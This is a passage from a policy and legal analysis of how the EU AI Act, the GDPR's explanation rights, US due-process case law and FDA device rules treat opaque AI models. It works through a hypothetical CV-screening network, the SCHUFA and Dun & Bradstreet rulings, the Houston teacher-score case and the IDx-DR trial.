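The European Commission rejected that argument in draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft because it doesn't change the system's purpose. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes the final choice. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system that profiles people can never use the exception. Scoring candidates on their likely performance at work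 almost certainly counts as profiling.

### What the vendor has to write

Article 11 requires the longest document, the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents. The vendor must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The vendor must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled the data, and attach signed and dated test reports.

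A vendor can provide most of this for a neural network. It can write that it trained the network on 200,000 past applications to predict whom recruiters invited to interview, and that it assumed those recruiters chose well. A reader can challenge that assumption without examining the network's weights. The phrase about parameters is harder to satisfy, because nobody can describe the relevance of each weight in a large network. The vendor would have to take the phrase to mean the main inputs and settings.

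Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum percentage. The vendor has to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Annex IV also requires it to describe why those metrics are appropriate, and the choice matters a great deal. Say the vendor tests its network on 1,000 applications, of which experienced recruiters judged 100 suitable. The network shortlists 120 people, including 72 of the suitable ones, and correctly rejects 852:

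$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{72+852}{1000}=92.4\%\qquad\text{suitable applicants found}=\frac{72}{100}=72\%$$

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would score 90%. The second shows that the network misses 28 suitable people. A breakdown by group can also show whether it misses some groups more often. If 20 of the suitable applicants had taken a career break and the network found only 8 of them, it found 40% of that group and 80% of the rest.

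Article 13 requires the vendor to pass much of this on to employers. The vendor's instructions must cover known circumstances that affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. They must also describe the oversight measures, any technical aids to interpreting outputs, and the maintenance the system needs. An employer who reads about the 40% figure can have a recruiter look at every rejected CV that contains a career break, without needing to know why the network does badly on such CVs.

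Under Article 14, the vendor must supply the system in a way that enables the recruiter, "as appropriate and proportionate", to override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The vendor does not have to prove that she has understood anything.

### Who checks the documents

The provider of a CV-screening system assesses its own compliance with the Act. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the text, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, check its technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that its development process matches that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and can sell the system without an outsider having to read the documentation, though national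 authorities can demand it later.

This is weaker than the independent validation that US regulators expected of banks from 2011, where the bank itself would lose money if its validators missed a fault. The CV vendor is assessing a product it wants to sell, and the product's mistakes mostly harm job applicants.

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Providers of biometric systems can choose to assess the systems themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards. If no such standards exist, they must use a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment prevents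 harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

A system must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A vendor that described its monthly updates in advance could therefore keep changing the network's weights without a new assessment.

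### Whether an opaque network can comply

The dispute is mostly about what Article 13 means when it requires that deployers be able to "interpret" a system's output. Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant a score of 72. The recruiter could interpret the score by looking up that, in the vendor's tests, 45% of people with scores between 70 and 75 were suitable. Or she could interpret it by learning which parts of the CV produced it. An opaque network can easily provide the test statistic, but only an approximate account of how the CV produced the score.

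On the narrower reading, instructions and performance figures are enough. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) defended this reading in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*, arguing that the proposed Act neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned black-box systems. The final wording supports this reading well. The words "where applicable" limit the duty to put explanatory information in the instructions, and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that an overseer works with whatever tools exist. Article 13 also ties the degree of transparency to the provider's and deployer's other duties in the same chapter, which does not contain the affected person's right to an explanation (Article 86).

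On the stricter reading, the system must give users some account of why it produced an output. The basic duty in Article 13 is not qualified by "where applicable", and the list of instructions is only a minimum. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures are *needed* to help deployers interpret outputs. The Act's preamble, in an edition by Mishcon de Reya, presents transparency as an answer to the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems, which a table of error rates does little to address. In practice, an employer that must explain a decision under Article 86 will also struggle to do so if the vendor has told it nothing about how the system produces its score.

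Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023, *Get Your Act Together*) also read the proposal as containing explainability requirements, and thought explainable-AI tools might meet many of them in practice. But they found that lawmakers and explainable-AI researchers meant fundamentally different things by transparency and explainability, and wanted the definitions aligned. The German technical association VDE describes explainability as supporting transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers, without calling it compulsory.

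The narrower reading fits the text better, so an opaque network can probably comply. A system that gives a score with no guidance on what it means would fail on either reading. The Commission has not settled the matter. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and it has promised later guidance on the requirements themselves. Neither set of guidelines would bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

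### The unfinished standards

Technical standards may determine what providers do in practice. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one on transparency, prEN 18229-2, and one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Both were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

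The oversight draft was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN. The table of contents DIN published lists clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, on training material for them, and on testing for automation bias. Testing would go beyond the Act's wording, which requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers. The division matters because a provider can design a good warning, but the employer deploying the system decides whether a recruiter has thirty seconds or ten minutes for each CV.

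*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests of human oversight ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For the CV screener, a checklist might confirm that the manual mentions automation bias. A vendor could pass it even if recruiters never noticed the system's errors. An experiment might give recruiters 200 scored CVs, 20 of them with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the wrong scores they catch.

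The quality management standard is further along: CEN closed the vote on it in June 2026, though its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists it as not harmonised. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it won't resolve what "interpret" means. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft can skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. In that case, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). An objection that the transparency standard requires too little of opaque models could therefore come too late to change the first edition.

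### The new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The lack of standards was one of the main reasons for the delay, and the regulation's preamble also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The law firm Cooley lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

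Older designs are also exempt from the new requirements until they are significantly changed. If the CV vendor lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make a system easier to understand.

Since the duties don't apply yet, no provider has had to withdraw an opaque system because of them, and no court has had to interpret Article 13 in a dispute over a sale. The Act is therefore not evidence that such a requirement makes systems safer or that companies can afford it. It is a more limited precedent, in that 27 countries agreed to make a system's sale conditional on users' ability to interpret it, across industries as different as banking and education. It also shows that such a condition can't work until there are standards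 and authorities to apply it, which the legislators found they lacked after passing the text in 2024.

Lawmakers weakened a related, general duty to understand AI within eighteen months of its taking effect. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 regulation replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee any individual's level. The European Union cited the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

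### Whether explanations help overseers

The stricter reading of Article 13 assumes that a recruiter who sees the reasons for a system's output will catch more errors. Experiments testing that assumption have had mostly discouraging results.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

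Those explanations may have been poor, a problem that *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) avoided by using models simple enough to show in full. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some saw its whole formula, while others saw only its inputs and its answer. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for any rule that relies on people catching a model's errors by understanding how it works.

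*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, is closer to the CV example. In it, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received AI recommendations on hiring and lending. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The study tested oversight in general rather than explanations, but it casts doubt on human review as a safeguard against biased screening.

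Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the AI's answer was hard to check without them and easier to check with them. The participants seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If a CV-screening tool reports that it found no forklift licence, a recruiter can look for one in a few seconds. If it reports small attributions for 300 features of the text, she can't quickly check them against the CV and will probably accept the score.

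## Rights of affected people to have a decision explained

Suppose the CV-screening network gives an applicant a score of 64, and the employer rejects her because it invites only people who score 70 or more. The vendor's instructions under the AI Act are for the employer. The applicant's own right to an explanation comes mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

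### The dispute over Articles 15 and 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a website might refuse someone a loan with no human involved. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

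Under Article 15, she can also ask the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process her data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation appears only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself.

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed, because lawmakers had mentioned it only in the preamble and Article 15 required only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as contesting the decision. On the first reading of Article 15, a lender could send every applicant the same list of the factors it scores, while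 on the second it would have to give each applicant information that helped them use those rights.

### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. According to the judgment, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

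This left her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and so didn't have to explain its logic, while the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU resolved this by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

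The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody complains. Calculating such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court had to decide whether the score determined the refusal and whether an exception applied.

By the same reasoning, the CV vendor may be making decisions about applicants if employers almost always reject anyone who scores below 70. If recruiters seriously reconsider those applicants, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

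### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the assessment company told CK it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

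In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had breached the GDPR. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the company had already told CK enough, so she went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

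On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person should be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. The controller must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

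### Why a formula is not enough

A controller can't comply just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Consider an invented credit model that estimates the probability *p* that a customer won't pay:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2-1.5c+0.3y}}$$

Here *c* is the number of unpaid debts on the customer's file and *y* is the number of years she has lived at her address. The company refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. A customer with one unpaid debt who moved a year ago has a risk of 31%. Every part of the formula is visible, but few customers could use it to work out why the company refused them.

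The company could instead tell her that without the unpaid debt, her risk would have been 9% and she would have got the contract. If she has paid the debt, she then knows what to contest. The CJEU wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK, in this way, how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This goes further than a US credit notice, in which the lender need not explain how a factor counted.

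Such an example can be valuable even if it doesn't show the person how to improve their score. The expert's list of data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. If a woman learned that she would have got the contract as a man, she would have strong grounds to allege discrimination.

The CJEU didn't set a rule for choosing between examples, so the company still has some freedom to pick a convenient one. In the invented model, the customer would also have got the contract if she had lived at her address for five years, because her risk would then have been 12%. If the company mentions only the address, its statement is true, but she never learns about the debt entry she could have disputed.

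The Vienna court also worried that a company could give a false explanation. The CJEU requires the controller to describe what it actually applied, which makes a false explanation unlawful. If Dun & Bradstreet gave the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, it has to explain the difference. But the CJEU did not adopt the suggestion that an explanation is meaningful only if the person can verify it herself, so she may need an authority or a court to find out whether it accurately describes the model.

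### Who decides what stays secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a general exclusion. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether to order full or partial disclosure. The controller can't use trade secrets to justify telling the person nothing.

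SCHUFA had decided for itself that its weights were secret, but under the 2025 ruling a scoring company must leave that decision to someone else. An authority could, for example, check the weights in private and give the applicant only a plain statement of which data counted against her.

The procedure is slow, however, and few people would pursue a case for years over a €10 phone contract. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour, and because the judgment only interpreted the law, the Vienna court still had to settle the dispute.

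### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke edition, 2026) covers decisions in which a human plays a real part, which Article 22 does not. A person can invoke it if a deployer based a decision about her on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

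The applicant who scored 64 could therefore ask the employer for an explanation even if a recruiter had made up his own mind after reading her CV. The employer might reply that the score put her near the bottom of the list and that the recruiter agreed she lacked recent experience. But the employer may not know why the network gave her 64. The CJEU addressed that problem in SCHUFA by holding the company that calculated the score responsible, whereas Article 86 puts the duty on the deployer alone. Article 86 also gives her no right to a human review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of explanations for fully automated decisions.

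Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the 2026 amendment left the AI Act's general start date unchanged and postponed only individual obligations. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before then.

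Even after that date, the Act's exemption for older designs will limit the right. If a private employer uses a network that went on sale in 2027 to reject an applicant in 2028, the applicant may have no claim under Article 86.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 included a change to Article 22 that would have let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

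EU governments began work on their own version in February 2026 with the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. The package is not yet law, and the security firm usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

The campaign group Liberties warns that another part of the package, the proposed changes to Article 12, would make it harder for people to access the data companies hold about them. CK obtained her right to an explanation through an access request, so new limits on such requests could weaken that right even if Article 22 stays the same.

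### Houston's secret teacher scores

Public employees in the United States can seek an explanation under the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a teacher's contractual right to keep her job can count as property.

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. As the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes, the model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. The rating depended on how large the difference was relative to its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. In simplified form:

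$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{growth of the teacher's students}-\text{state average growth}}{\text{standard error}}$$

A teacher whose index was below −2 got the lowest rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS kept its code and methods secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. Teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores with the information they had, and neither could their expert witness, who had much more access to the code. If a teacher found an error, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

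Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. The Houston court compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed. In the controllers' case, an appeals court had ruled that a general description of the laboratory's methods did not make up for the lost chance to test the result. In May 2017 the Houston court held that the same principle applied to the teachers' scores.

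The court wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret to allow due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. It did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets.

The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the model was too unreliable to judge them rationally. The court held that the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. One of the teachers' own experts had conceded that there was good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results. The district therefore didn't have to prove that the model was a good measure of teaching.

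The ruling allowed the due process claim to continue but did not resolve it. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district settled in October 2017, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores. According to the union's press release, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction lasts as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge her score. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the ruling can't have caused it to drop the model, though the lawsuit may have contributed.

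### What people need to contest a decision

Both courts wanted people to be able to contest decisions, but the explanation a person needs for this depends on what may have gone wrong. CK needed to know whether the company had used false data or an unlawful factor, so plain reasons would help her more than a formula. The Houston teachers feared that someone had miscalculated their scores, and they needed the data and the exact method to check. A changed-input example could show a teacher with an index of −2.1 that −1.9 would have given her a better rating, but not whether −2.1 was correct.

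Neither court required anyone to explain a model's internal workings for their own sake. An opaque network could probably satisfy both courts, but its owner would have to give truthful reasons and let an independent expert reproduce the score from the person's record. The owner could check the reasons by changing the network's inputs and rerunning it.

As with US credit notices, an explanation of one decision can't reveal a pattern. A suitable applicant could use her rights to learn that she was denied an interview because of a career break, but only from the vendor's test results could she learn that the network passed over most suitable applicants with career breaks.

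## Medical devices authorised on performance evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI medical devices mainly on performance evidence, which it judges against each device's intended use. The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, which patients it suits and who operates it. A company that tests a lung-scan reader on adults can't market it for children on that evidence. US law doesn't require manufacturers to explain an AI device's results to patients, although it does require lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

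### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kind of safety question.

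A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the device on evidence about the device itself and sets conditions, known as special controls, for every later device of that type. Later devices can use the first one as their predicate. Devices in the highest-risk class generally need premarket approval, for which the company must provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

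The weakness of the 510(k) route is that a device can be equivalent to a predicate that nobody tested well. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates. Small losses of accuracy could also build up along a chain, because they are hard to detect. A trial with 200 sick patients measures a sensitivity of 87% to within about five percentage points, so it can't reliably tell a device that finds 87% of cases from one that finds 84%.

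Even so, the FDA has refused to replace this check with monitoring after sale. The Australian company Harrison.ai asked it to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a related device on the market and kept up monitoring and training. In a final order of 17 September 2026, the FDA refused to exempt four kinds of software, according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026). It found that the company hadn't shown the review to be unnecessary for safety and effectiveness.

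### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, the first AI system it had authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. To use IDx-DR, staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports either whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy or that the pictures are not good enough.

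*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The company, IDx, paid for the trial and designed it with advice from the FDA. In the first half of 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and were given four hours of training. A contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

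A professional photographer then took a second, more thorough set of images of each participant with a different camera. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's results, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. In the trial, 819 people had both a verdict and a software result.

| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
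|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{173}{198}=87.4\%\qquad\text{specificity}=\frac{556}{621}=89.5\%$$

Partway through, the trial had begun recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough cases. After a statistical correction for this, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%.

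Both results were above the preset thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Another 40 people had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

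A positive result is also less conclusive than these percentages may suggest. Of the 238 people with a positive result, 73% had the disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give

$$\frac{0.872\times0.10}{0.872\times0.10+0.093\times0.90}\approx51\%$$

so about half the referrals would be unnecessary. The FDA considered this a small harm, since people with diabetes are supposed to see an eye specialist every year anyway. It was also fairly relaxed about missed cases because retinopathy progresses slowly and the next screening might find them. All the most severe cases in the trial tested positive.

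An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the novice photographers and partly to the better images that the Wisconsin readers used, which showed disease in parts of the retina that the software's images didn't cover. If the company had submitted only the laboratory result, it would have greatly understated how many cases its product misses.

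### What the FDA asked about the software's internals

The FDA considered how IDx-DR works. According to its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the company had to fully characterise the software's technical parameters, describe its algorithms and analyse how each component could fail. The FDA said that the software could analyse the specific features that matter to a retina specialist.

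IDx-DR's design is unusually easy to understand. It has separate detectors, most of them neural networks, for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Knowing this helped the researchers interpret the odd result that the software gave fewer false alarms for people over 65. This is probably because younger retinas have a shiny membrane that a detector can mistake for fatty deposits.

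However, the special controls don't require this design. They call for documentation, clinical performance data with confidence intervals, operator training and detailed labelling. A competing company could meet them with one large network that produces a diagnosis directly from a photograph. They also don't require the company to explain why the software missed 25 people, or to tell a doctor which lesion led to a positive result.

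The FDA relied on limits to the product's use rather than on such explanations. It authorised IDx-DR for one disease, for adults without an earlier diagnosis, and with one model of camera. The limit to one disease matters because a specialist examining an eye may notice other problems. In the trial, the software did not flag 6 of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. These cases didn't count as errors because glaucoma is outside the intended use. The label warns doctors that the product doesn't screen for it.

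The FDA cleared a competitor, AEYE-DS, in 2022 through the 510(k) route that IDx-DR had opened. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists thresholds of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, so the device had to detect a smaller share of sick patients than IDx-DR had to four years earlier. In a trial with 531 people, AEYE-DS achieved 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

### Changing a model after authorisation

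A trial result applies to the version tested, but software companies often update their products. In 2018, the FDA therefore had IDx provide a protocol specifying how large a change to the algorithm would need a new 510(k) submission.

A new version of a device can be cleared on limited evidence. For the IDx-DR update cleared in 2022, the company ran the new version on stored images from the 2017 trial and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Reusing old images is cheap and allows a direct comparison with the earlier version. But the company had already seen these images, and developers who know the correct answers can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. When the company moved to a handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, it ran a new prospective study at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption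 bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

Since December 2022, US law has also let a company ask the FDA to approve future changes to a device in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the method for testing each one and the risks. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its model on images from new hospitals and release it without another submission if its sensitivity on fresh test images is at least 85%. The EU's AI Act similarly allows for planned changes. In both cases the regulator approves a testing procedure without having seen the model that will be tested.

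### Software that escapes review if a clinician can check its basis

Understanding does matter in one part of US device law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so that software needs no FDA authorisation. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions, all of which software must meet to be excluded.

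The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

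The first condition excludes nearly all AI that analyses scans, however well its makers can explain it. The fourth works as an understanding requirement, because the company must show clinicians the basis of a recommendation. A company that can't do this may still sell its software by going through device review and showing the FDA performance evidence instead.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and reporting which patients the data came from and how well the software performed. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Most of this concerns the model's data and limits rather than its inner workings, and the FDA mentions AI techniques as one acceptable approach, so an opaque model is not excluded outright.

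In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would not exempt it from regulation as a device because the developers don't properly disclose its inputs, don't say whether the test data were independent of the training data, and don't tell the doctor which key variables are behind each recommendation. The developers of a neural network could try to identify those variables with SHAP or a similar method. But the guidance includes no test of whether such an explanation is faithful, and the FDA wouldn't normally check because exempt software skips its review.

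The fourth condition also depends on whether the doctor has time to review the software's advice. A doctor who must act within minutes doesn't, and the FDA warns that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated advice. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The experiments described earlier suggest that clinicians may not catch many errors even when they have time, because people who saw a model's full formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

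The FDA loosened its position in January 2026. It had listed risk scores and disease probabilities, in a chart of its earlier policy, among the outputs that made software a device. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

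Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for more than minor revisions. The agency's commissioner presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. The FDA kept the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, because it comes from the statute.

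### How much evidence the devices have

According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that none of the listed devices uses generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate and monitor such devices.

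Few of the listed devices have gone through anything like the IDx-DR trial. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective evidence, meaning the company ran the software on cases already on file. For 93 of the 130, no public report described testing at more than one site. A later review, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found that 8.6% of orthopaedic devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, and 22.8% had no clinical testing because their makers relied on similarity to a predicate. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that high-quality trials supported 3.2% of cardiology devices.

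Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence that AI devices help patients. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

These numbers probably understate the evidence. The researchers found trials through registry links in the FDA's public summaries, which leave out much of what companies submit. The IDx-DR trial was on the public registry, but the FDA's summary doesn't cite the registration, so a search like this could miss even that trial. But doctors judging whether a device works also have to rely on public evidence.

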